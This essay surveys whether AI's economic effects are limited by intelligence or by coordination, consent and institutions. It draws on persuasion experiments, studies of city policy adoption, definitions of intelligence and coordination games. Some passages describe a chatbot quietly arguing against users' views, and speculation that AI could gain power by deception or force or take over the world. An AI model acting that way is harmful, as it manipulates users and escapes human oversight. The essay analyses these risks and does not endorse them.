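If consent is the scarce input, AI might supply it by changing people's minds. A commenter on a forum copy of *Heretical thoughts on AI* suggested using language models to mass-produce letters in support of housing developments and to argue for better laws. The commenter conceded this could become an arms race but hoped the side with better facts would win.

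In the largest experiment on AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) also measured whether bigger models persuade better. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The leading models of early 2025 moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. For one of those models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

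Across all the models, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with only 1.59 more points of persuasion. If that trend continued, ten more points would take about two million times as much computing power. Developers can make a model more persuasive with less computing power than that. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because of how OpenAI had trained them after their initial training. But the AI's effect in the 2026 experiment with elite debaters, which used newer systems, was only slightly above the best result from 2025. The comparison is rough because the two designs differ, but persuasion doesn't seem to be improving nearly as fast as AI's mathematics or programming.

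Whether a law or a building permit goes through may depend more on what people do than on what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 17,950 responses, in which AI asked people to sign real petitions. In the second, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral one. But the approaches that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. AI may therefore be better at mobilising supporters than at winning over the opponents who are blocking a law or permit.

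Participants in these experiments were all paid to take part in the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single, openly persuasive conversation. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the quiet version would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open one by 21 points.

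The main difficulty was getting the argument in front of people. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users assigned to the persuasive version never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Users who did encounter it didn't change their views much, perhaps because a passing mention is less persuasive than a full discussion. Users of the persuasive version also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. An official whose job includes reading submissions may pay more attention, but most people whose consent a project needs don't have to listen.

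### Does winning the argument change the law?

AI can influence decisions that voters make directly. Chatbots shifted opinions on a Massachusetts ballot measure by at least ten points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. But most rules and permits depend on officials, who often fail to act on evidence they have gathered themselves.

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of changes to their letters and other messages. The cities later adopted the changes from only 27% of the trials, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. Collins reports in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 30% of the changes that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had apparently made things worse. The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial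 had altered a message that the city already sent. This was also true of electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so DellaVigna and colleagues think organisational inertia explains the pattern better than money does.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment in Brazil. When mayors were told about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, their municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The policy was simple and effective, and a mayor can probably introduce it without asking many other people.

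A contested law is harder. In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan partly blame the weakness of American policymaking on decades of accumulating veto points, the stages at which somebody can block a decision. Suppose a law must pass five of them, each with an independent 50% chance. It would succeed about 3% of the time. If persuasion raised the chance at each stage to 60%, the law would succeed about 8% of the time. Even with a 90% chance at each stage, it would succeed only about 59% of the time. Real decisions aren't independent, and popular support can get a law through several stages at once. But an AI that only slightly sways each decision-maker will often leave the final result unchanged.

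### Could AI replace the slow organisation?

New organisations run largely by AI may also outcompete the slow ones. Even sceptics of fast change expect AI to do a lot of management. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most big decisions to AI.

Competition can replace a slow organisation only if newcomers can enter the market, customers can switch to them, and the newcomers don't need the old organisation's permission. Software companies roughly meet those conditions. The FDA doesn't, because a drug company can't take its application to a rival American regulator. Existing firms and professions can also keep newcomers out. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars, even though they are safer than human drivers.

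Amodei suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match or beat the 10% annual growth that several East Asian economies achieved in the late twentieth century. He recognises that governments would have to agree to use them and that some would be sceptical. Governments that struggle to approve projects such as roads may find it even harder to hand economic policy over to AI.

An AI could also take control without people's consent. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay on the risks of AI, Amodei writes that a country of AI geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. A takeover would remove some bureaucratic obstacles, but Amodei treats it as a danger, and his forecasts of AI's benefits assume AI systems that obey the law. Those forecasts therefore still depend on people agreeing to be governed or managed differently.

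### Could AI find a way around the obstacle?

Malaria is Amodei's best example. Health workers have to treat people each time they catch it, so a vaccine that worked after one dose would make a campaign much simpler. A gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population, could go further and wipe out the mosquitoes through one or a few central actions, instead of a campaign that treats millions of people individually. Dourado makes a similar point about drugs that replace surgery, since a few pills can replace a team of highly trained specialists.

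This kind of solution works when the obstacle blocks a particular method. Treating millions of people for malaria is difficult, but few of them object to getting rid of the disease. Housing is different because neighbours who oppose more homes on their street object to the result, so a cheaper way of building the homes would not change their minds.

The new method may also need consent of its own. Mosquitoes cross borders, so a country that released a gene drive would be deciding for its neighbours too. The health workers would no longer need millions of people to cooperate, but they would need a collective political decision, which is where Amodei says technologies tend to get stuck.

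Growth could also come from places or industries that the obstacle doesn't affect. A LessWrong reader commenting on *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* estimated that the semiconductor industry could become the main driver of faster growth around 2040 if it grew by 30% a year, or around 2030 if it grew by 100% a year. The reader thought China would probably take the lead in growth if America failed to provide the energy. World output would then rise despite American permitting rules, though this would not help an American who wants a cheaper home.

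### Where these arguments go wrong

Dourado recalls watching a clip of a surfer over a dial-up modem as a teenager, at about one frame per second, and concluding that online video would never work. He was right about the constraint but wrong to treat it as permanent. People make the same mistake when they assume the current length of clinical trials is fixed.

An argument can just as easily assume a constraint away. In what Amodei calls a dream scenario, poor countries grow by 20% a year, half from AI-enabled economic decisions and half from new technology. GDP per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000. Ignoring population growth, ten years of 20% growth would raise it to about $12,400, and ten years of 10% growth, from technology alone, to about $5,200. Much of the improvement therefore depends on governments agreeing to follow the AI's advice. Amodei says this won't happen by default,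 but anyone who repeats the 20% figure as a forecast is assuming that governments will agree.

People often confuse obstacles that delay a result with obstacles that put a ceiling on it. Suppose every drug needs a ten-year trial, and AI produces ten times as many good drugs. If all the trials can run in parallel, patients will wait ten years and then receive ten times as many new treatments a year. If there are only enough patients or reviewers for the present number of trials, the number of new treatments a year will never rise. Cowen's FDA example is about the rate of approval, which is a ceiling. Amodei mostly discusses how long experiments and trials take, which is a delay, and he thinks much of the work can be done in parallel. Both could be right about the facts they cite and still reach opposite conclusions.

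Dourado's essay also shows the risk of generalising from a few industries to the whole economy. He discusses four large industries and concludes that the economy will keep stagnating unless people remove the obstacles in them. But if half of the economy didn't grow at all and the other half grew by 10% a year, the whole economy would grow by 5% in the first year, more than twice the usual American rate. Growth might then slow as spending shifted towards the stagnant half, as Baumol described. To reach his conclusion, Dourado would need to show that the remaining industries can't grow that fast, or that spending would shift quickly. The only other industry he examines is media, which he expects AI to transform but which makes up perhaps 2% of world output.

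### Diminishing returns to intelligence itself

So far, both sides have assumed that more intelligence would keep helping if the other inputs kept up. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, doubts this. In posts from March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion, Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". On this view, intelligence is a kind of efficiency, so it has a maximum. Chollet compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which matters less and less once the ball is nearly a sphere. He accepts that machines are faster and have better memories than people, but thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

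Smith distinguishes Chollet's view from Teslo's, which is that governance and other frictions are slowing AI's effects. Faster approvals would make extra intelligence more valuable if Teslo is right, but Chollet's view implies that extra intelligence would eventually achieve little even with instant approvals and unlimited laboratories.

The phrase "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence" can mean that other inputs become scarce, which is how Amodei uses it, or that more intelligence would not help even if those inputs were plentiful. One way to tell the two apart is to supply more of the other inputs and see whether intelligence starts to help again. For example, a larger particle accelerator would give clever physicists something new to explain, but no amount of data or funding would help anyone predict a fair coin toss.

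Chaotic systems, like coin tosses, are hard to predict. If errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about ten days. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, think human forecasters are already close to this kind of limit on questions such as who will win an election, and predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people on them.

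Smith's essay opens with an AI model disproving the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, so mathematicians were evidently not close to a limit in their own field. Chollet himself says that even smart people haven't quite reached the bound. Smith thinks people may be close to it for everyday judgements, such as deciding where to get lunch. The remaining gains probably vary a great deal from task to task, so a single answer for intelligence in general isn't very useful.

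Smith also argues that AI could raise productivity enormously even if it never became much smarter than people. The supply of human minds depends on birth rates, but anyone with enough money can build more data centres to run more copies of an AI. That would increase the quantity of thinking without improving its quality, and shortages of other inputs could still limit the productivity gains. AI might also find what he calls "cloud laws", patterns too complex for a person to understand or explain but regular enough for a machine to use.

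His other example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says nobody, even at Zeiss, knows how the company does this, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. He thinks firms could record their workers with sensors and smart glasses, and that AI could piece together this kind of knowledge and improve on it. The workers would first have to agree to the recording, which might make them easier to replace.

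## Whether governance and bureaucracy count as intelligence

Nobody at Zeiss can explain how the company makes its mirrors, so the company seems to have an ability that none of its employees has. Many writers call this kind of ability intelligence, and they apply the word to markets, courts and tax offices too. If they are right, coordination is a kind of intelligence, and it makes no sense to ask which of the two the world is short of.

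Much of the confusion arises because people use "intelligence" in two senses and seldom say which they mean. In the *narrow sense*, intelligence is the cognitive capability of a single reasoner, such as a chemist or an AI model. In the *broad sense*, it is the ability of any system, including a market or a state, to reach goals. A planning department full of brilliant people who block one another's work has plenty of intelligence in the narrow sense but little in the broad sense.

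### Institutions as information processors

The case for calling institutions intelligent starts with how little one person can take in. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and Nobel laureate in economics, argued that people can't process all the complexity around them, so they "satisfice", or settle for a solution that is good enough. Institutions help by dividing a problem among many people and directing each person's attention to a small part of it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2026) build on Simon's work and describe markets, bureaucracies and democracies as ways of processing information, and AI as a new one.

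These systems all rely on what Farrell and Shalizi call *coarse-grainings*, simplified summaries that keep some features of the world and drop the rest. A baker can infer from a rising price that wheat is scarce without knowing about the drought. A census sorts millions of households into a few categories. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting every load. These summaries let millions of strangers deal with one another, but they favour some people over others. The owners of Chicago's grain elevators mixed just enough good grain into a poor batch to reach a higher grade, and farmers felt robbed by a system they found hard to challenge.

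The political scientist Charles Lindblom called his 1965 book *The Intelligence of Democracy*. In a passage that Farrell and Shalizi quote, he compares coordination to an iceberg. Central direction is the visible part, but a great deal of coordination comes from people adjusting to one another. For example, a highways department postpones roadworks because the water company is about to dig up the same street. Nobody has to plan the combined result, so the intelligence in Lindblom's title doesn't belong to any one planner or voter.

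Definitions from AI research can also cover institutions. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter once collected about 70 definitions of intelligence, according to Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. Their own, from 2007, is roughly the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also expressed it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could describe. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments count for more. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

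The formula doesn't require the agent to be a single mind. A ministry receives reports and issues orders, so it could be π. But the agent has to do well in many different environments, and most institutions have only a few jobs. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy, and calls the accounting system "functionally more intelligent than he was". By Legg and Hutter's standard that seems wrong, because the scribe could haggle, find his way home and probably learn another trade, while the system could only keep track of grain. The example does show that an institution can do a job that nobody inside it understands.

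Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a *collective superintelligence* as a system of many smaller minds that far outperforms any existing cognitive system across many general fields. Today's firms and governments don't meet that standard, but the definition puts them on the same scale. Bostrom suggests that present-day humanity could be approaching superintelligence compared with humanity in the Pleistocene, the period that ended with the last ice age.

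*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, also uses organisations as the comparison, describing artificial superintelligence as a system that is more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. The report says that legal and regulatory constraints will matter greatly, but does not cover them. A machine could therefore outperform a drug regulator at every cognitive task and count as superintelligent without having the authority to approve drugs.

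### Goals that no formula can combine

Legg and Hutter's formula also needs a single number for how well the agent did, but most public bodies have several goals that nobody has combined into one measure. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from Simon and two co-authors. The Work Projects Administration, which employed Americans during the Depression, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. Suppose one project would employ 1,000 people at once, and another would employ 400 but leave behind a dam. The two can't be ranked by calculation until somebody decides how many jobs the dam is worth.

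Farrell and Shalizi conclude that such choices are political and that optimisation can't settle them. This would be true however capable the AI was. They also predict that today's leading models and their near-future successors won't reliably make these trade-offs better than groups of people do. That prediction is less certain. An AI might propose compromises that most people prefer to officials' own, but people would still have to accept its judgement of how much each goal matters.

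The way an institution processes information can also make it worse at reaching its goals. In Maoist China, officials exaggerated the size of the harvests in provincial statistics. The central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The officials need not have been stupid, and cleverer ones with the same reasons to exaggerate might have done it more convincingly. A state can therefore become less intelligent in the broad sense while everyone who works for it remains just as intelligent in the narrow sense.

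### Rules, authority and force

The economist Douglass North defined institutions as constraints that people devise to structure their dealings with each other. A speed limit is an institution in this sense. It exists outside any one driver's head, and it doesn't reason. On this definition, it seems odd to call an institution intelligent, even if intelligent people designed it.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, starts from North's definition and argues that progress in individual reasoning does not carry over to institutions. An AI could learn everything a culture has to teach, he argues, and still be unable to take part in a court or a legislature. He also calls a legal system "a distributed reasoning system" and cites Edwin Hutchins' research on ship navigation, which found that solutions came from the crew, instruments and procedures together. In his view, institutions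 do reason, but improving a single reasoner cannot reproduce that reasoning.

Bakshi concludes that general intelligence requires being able to participate in institutions. Part of what he means is the ability to do things like follow rules and reason about them, which an AI might learn. But participation also depends on permission. A person doesn't become less intelligent when the law bars them from voting or signing contracts, and neither would an AI if the courts refused to hear it as a witness.

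The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objects more directly to broad definitions. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The person he was talking to replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the point, and adds that the definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you.

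Legg and Hutter's definition can avoid this objection if the agent is Stalin, because it averages performance over all kinds of environments and he had a secret police in only one of them. But if the agent is the Soviet state, the police are part of the agent, and the broad sense counts their power as intelligence, which is what Patel objects to.

Authority can also change while cognitive capability stays the same. A president who leaves office at noon is just as intelligent that afternoon but can no longer command the army. Tax offices need both cognitive capability and authority. A program could do the cognitive work of calculating everyone's tax bill in seconds, but people pay partly because a court can seize their property if they don't, and partly because they accept that the government has a right to tax them.

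Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he argues that training AI on tasks such as coding does not bring it much closer to having power. A reader replied that an AI with the right training data could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and run as thousands of cooperating copies. Such an AI would be better at gaining authority, perhaps dangerously so, but it would still have to gain it by persuasion, purchase, deception or force.

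### Coordination as a skill

Patel also argues that intelligence does more for groups than for the people who have it. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain grew powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who has found that test scores predict the success of countries much better than they predict individual incomes. Patel says this is because cleverer societies save and cooperate more. That may be part of the reason, but rich countries also have better schools and healthier children, which raise test scores.

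If cleverer people do cooperate better, coordination must be partly a skill. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) treats it as one and identifies four capabilities that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments they will believe, and having institutions that support cooperation.

One of their examples is a driver, human or machine, trying to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver would make room if she were sure the car would keep moving and not stay in her lane. The first driver has to work out what she is worried about, signal the plan and give her a reason to believe it. A more capable driver can do the first two better, but whether she believes the signal may depend on something outside the driver, such as a reputation, a traffic law or a device that her car can check.

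A capable agent can help create those supports for cooperation. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which tests cooperation between language models in a board game, counts designing contracts that encourage people to keep agreements as a cooperative skill. But a well-designed contract may achieve little if no court will enforce it and neither side cares about its reputation. Dafoe and colleagues use the term "social intelligence" for the ability of groups to cooperate to solve their problems. By that definition, a group could gain social intelligence because its members became more skilled or because someone set up a court to enforce their agreements.

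An agent that solves problems well alone may not solve them well with others. *CooperBench* (2026) found that AI coding agents did much worse when they cooperated than when a single agent handled the same total workload. Psychologists have also tried to measure the intelligence of human groups separately from that of their members. But some coordination depends on reasoning. In Conversations with Tyler's *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment*, the psychologist Steven Pinker says that GDP would be "almost nonexistent" if people couldn't reason about what everyone knows that everyone else knows.

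So AI could partly make up for a lack of coordination through intelligence alone. It could translate between two departments that use the same words differently, or notice a deal that both sides would prefer. Farrell and Shalizi expect language models to be extremely good at translating jargon. Jargon causes the American armed services enough trouble that the Department of Defense runs a programme to standardise it. But Farrell and Shalizi add that some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the services operate, and that a smooth translation could hide these.

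Better coordination within a group can also harm people outside it. Dafoe and colleagues warn that groups can use cooperative skills to exclude or coerce others. Firms in a price-fixing cartel, for example, coordinate closely to overcharge their customers.

### An argument that changes meaning halfway

People rarely write the following argument out in full, but many optimistic forecasts depend on something like it:

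1. Intelligence built civilisation.
2. AI will soon have more intelligence than people.
3. Therefore AI could rebuild civilisation, or quickly improve on it.

The first premise is plausible if "intelligence" is meant in the broad sense, which includes markets, laws and the habit of writing things down. But the evidence for the second premise, such as a model's scores on mathematics or programming tests, is usually about the narrow sense. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the word changes meaning between the premises, a mistake philosophers call equivocation.

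The argument still fails if "intelligence" has the narrow sense throughout. Evans and colleagues argue that the great leaps in human history, such as language, writing and law, came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. If they are right, intelligence in the narrow sense was necessary for civilisation but not sufficient. The second premise is much harder to support if the word has the broad sense throughout, because test scores would no longer be enough. We would need evidence that AI systems could do what courts, markets and governments do, including getting people to cooperate with them.

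The argument could work with the extra premise that AI systems can create or join the arrangements through which people coordinate. This premise is worth taking seriously because copies of one model might trust one another more easily than strangers do, and they could share information very quickly. But better coordination among the copies would not secure the agreement of other people, such as a neighbour's consent to a power line.

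Farrell and Shalizi describe someone who seems to have relied on this reasoning. Shortly after Trump won his second term, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the American federal government, whether firing large numbers of expert employees would endanger national security. The person replied that it was a non-issue, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. Besides their staff's reasoning, agencies depend on their staff's legal authority, contacts in other agencies and unwritten knowledge of local conditions. Even if AI could by now reason as well as every fired employee, the government would still have had to rebuild these deliberately.

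A more careful version appears in a 2025 paper by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier. They imagine a "single, vast AGI system" that could do all of a bureaucracy's work, but accept that it might make government harder to understand and reduce people's freedom. Farrell and Shalizi criticise the paper, arguing that besides carrying out orders, officials reinterpret goals, adapt policies to local circumstances and bargain with other departments.

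Farrell and Shalizi also argue that AI systems, as statistical models, will always do worse on rare cases than on common ones. This objection looks weaker than the one about conflicting goals. Genewein and colleagues include in their list of recent AI achievements a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. No training text contained that proof, so AI systems can evidently handle some kinds of novelty. They could still be bad at other kinds of task, such as noticing the one unusual letter among 10,000 public comments.

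### Making the claim true by definition

The opposite mistake is to explain every failure of coordination as a lack of intelligence by counting coordination as intelligence too. In that broad sense, the European Union still changes its clocks because it isn't intelligent enough, as a system, to reach a decision. But the same explanation fits every goal that any group fails to reach, so "intelligence is the bottleneck" can no longer be wrong. It also doesn't help us predict what AI will do, because the governments still disagree about summer and winter time.

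People who call such a disagreement a lack of intelligence often predict that AI will solve it, since AI is a source of intelligence. But AI companies sell intelligence in the narrow sense of cognitive capability, which may or may not help 27 governments agree. Using the broader sense to describe the disagreement doesn't make a better model more likely to end it.

Sceptics can protect their claim in much the same way. If a hospital doesn't use an AI system, sceptics can blame a lack of coordination even when the system gives bad advice. "Coordination" then covers anything that stops people from adopting a technology, including the technology's own faults.

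### The argument between Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who thinks AI could well kill everyone, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates are a poor way to find the truth, and set out his arguments there instead. Alexander (2026) quotes and answers them in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker's first argument is about the word "intelligence".

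Pinker objects that predictions of doom treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, clever humans and an all-knowing AI. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will be more intelligent than people. He says his argument depends on nothing more philosophical than that. As evidence that mental abilities are correlated, he notes that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. He sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that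 translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

Alexander has a better record than Pinker of predicting what models can do. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 struggled with simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 could do the sums, and Alexander notes that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

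But Pinker's point about observation and experiment doesn't depend on whether intelligence is one quantity or many, because even the most capable model may have to wait for a clinical trial to finish. Alexander's evidence that abilities are correlated also doesn't show that a cleverer system will have more power. Test scores measure intelligence in the narrow sense, while "a quantity of power" is closer to the broad sense. Alexander needs a further argument to connect the two, and he may well have one, since a system that is better at science, persuasion and planning has more ways to gain power.

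The dispute continued for weeks. Pinker replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* on 23 November. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) judged the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. She observed that both men consider the machine dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it, and that they differ only over what kind of thing it is. Her Rand asks "Smarter at what?" when Alexander calls the machine smarter than humans.

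We can often rank two systems by capability without a unit of measurement, even if, as Brock complained in December, nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities. If GPT-6 does better than GPT-3 on practically every task, it is more capable, however one defines intelligence. The ranking becomes unclear only when each system is better at something, as when a model can prove theorems that its users can't, but they can better predict which of their colleagues will object to a plan. Anyone comparing the two then has to say which task matters.

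### What an added AI system changes

A forecaster can avoid most of this dispute by asking how a group's results change when it starts using a particular AI system. In Boston, a better algorithm changed the bus routes but not the school timetable. That is true whether we call the school district intelligent, call its rules a form of reasoning, or call only the people and machines inside it intelligent.

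A forecaster using this approach has to name the system, the group, the result and the period, and say whether the group changes its rules at the same time. Suppose a planning office takes 90 days to decide an application, and an AI that reads the documents cuts this to 80. The council then allows the AI to approve simple applications itself, and the wait falls to 20 days. The AI saved the first 10 days under the old rules, but the other 60 also depended on the council's decision to let it approve applications.

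But the council also gave away some of its authority. To see how much that mattered, it could give a junior clerk, working without AI, the same power to approve simple applications. If the wait fell to 25 days, the new authority alone would have saved 65 days, and the AI only five more. If the wait fell only to 85 days because the clerk couldn't read the applications fast enough, the office would have needed both the AI and the new authority. The council could run this comparison without deciding whether a planning office is intelligent.

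## Why groups fail to coordinate, and which failures better reasoning can remove

People who want the same thing can still fail to coordinate. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner defined a team as a group whose members share one goal but know different things and make different decisions. Because they share a goal, members have no reason to lie to one another or break promises. If a team fails, its members must lack information, be unable to process the information they have, or be unable to predict what the others will do.

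Most groups aren't teams in this sense. The parents and planners in Boston wanted different school timetables, and two companies negotiating a price want different prices. Such groups can have all of a team's problems, plus others caused by their conflicting goals.

We can see which of these problems AI could solve by imagining a group of perfect reasoners, who draw every correct conclusion from what they know but have no extra information. If they would succeed where real people fail, cognitive capability was the bottleneck. Otherwise, AI can help only by changing something else, such as what people know, what they can promise or what they stand to gain.

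### Working out a plan

In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialism could not work, because planners without market prices had no way to compare costs. To choose between copper and steel pipes, for example, a planner has to work out much of the rest of the plan, because others need the copper for cables and the steel for bridges. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find suitable prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short. In the 1960s he added that a computer could solve the whole set of equations in less than a second.

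No computer of the 1960s could have done that for millions of products. If the work grows with the cube of the number of products, for instance, a plan for a million products takes a billion times as much work as a plan for a thousand. Perfect reasoners would not face this obstacle, and faster computers and better algorithms reduce it, just as a better algorithm improved Boston's bus routes.

### Knowledge that planners don't have

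In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody ever has all the facts a planner would need. He thought this was a bigger obstacle than solving the planner's equations. A shopkeeper knows that her freezer is about to fail, and a driver knows that his lorry comes back half empty on Thursdays. A planner who reasoned perfectly would still plan badly without these facts, because she could not deduce them.

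Some knowledge, like the skills of Zeiss's mirror makers, is hard to put into words. Even knowledge that is easy to describe takes time to share. Suppose two repair technicians at the same firm both drive to the same customer one day in five, wasting $100 each time. Phoning each other every morning would save $20 a day on average. If the call takes $30 worth of their time, even perfect reasoners won't make it, and the wasted trips will continue. An AI system that can compare their schedules for $1 would stop the wasted trips without making the technicians any cleverer.

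AI could make it easy to send many such messages. *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?*, a forum post, imagines a software company where an AI watches developers, notes how they fix each bug and advises the next person who runs into it. The post predicts that people will resist, because such systems seem to work better the more they invade privacy.

The developers might also stop being a team if they think the company will use the recordings to judge or replace them, because they would then have a reason to hide what they know. Similarly, Soviet factory managers often understated what their factories could produce, because planners who learned the truth would raise the targets. More computing power might have helped planners catch some of them by comparing similar factories, but it would not have given the managers a reason to be honest.

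### Guessing what other people will do

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place or time. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. They relied on what would seem obvious to the other person, because logic alone could not single out a place when any place works as long as both people pick it. Perfect reasoners who knew nothing about each other's habits would probably miss each other, though one text message would solve the problem.

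A message may not be enough to coordinate a group if its members stand to lose by trusting the wrong person. In the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, each hunter can join a stag hunt or catch a hare alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and the stag escapes unless everyone turns up. All the hunters would prefer to hunt the stag together, but each should join only if there is at least a 75% chance that all the others will come. If each of the others is 95% likely to come, independently, that chance is 77% with five others but only 74% with six, so in a group of seven each hunter would do better to catch a hare.

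The hunters aren't strictly a team, because one who goes after a hare still eats while the others go hungry. But they agree on the best outcome, so they need only reassurance that the others will do their part. Crowdfunding sites provide this by collecting pledges and charging nobody unless the total reaches a target. AI could make similar arrangements worthwhile for smaller and less standard projects. For example, 40 neighbours might each be willing to insulate their homes if enough others joined in to earn a bulk discount. An AI system could interview them, draft the terms and collect the pledges, and a contract would make the pledges binding.

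### When each person gains by not cooperating

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses these traditional payoffs. Your payoff comes first in each pair.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

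In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. You do better by defecting either way, and so does the other player, so two perfect reasoners get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Two fishing fleets that share the same waters face a similar choice about how much to catch, and they may overfish even if their captains understand exactly how it will ruin them both.

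Repeating the game can change this. Suppose that after every round the players meet again with probability d, and that each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Cooperating earns 3 per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − d). Defecting now earns 5, then 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good when d is 1/2 or more. Even then, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because if both players expect the other always to defect, neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

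If the players know that there will be exactly ten rounds, perfect reasoning leaves them worse off. Both will defect in the tenth round because no one can punish them afterward. Cooperating in the ninth round therefore earns them nothing in the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. They end up with 10 points each instead of the 30 they would get by always cooperating. In experiments, people often cooperate for much of a game like this, and do better as a result.

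AI agents could share reliable records of who had defected, which would give even strangers a reputation to protect. Two copies of one AI model in the same situation will tend to choose alike, so the usual argument for defecting, which treats each player's choice as independent of the other's, may not apply to them. Some decision theorists conclude that such copies should cooperate even in a single round. This reasoning would not help a copy cooperate with a person or a different model.

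### Bargaining when each side has a secret

Suppose one person owns a machine that another might want to buy. It is worth s to the seller and b to the buyer. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the two values are independent, and each side knows only its own. If they traded whenever b was higher than s, their combined gain would average 1/6.

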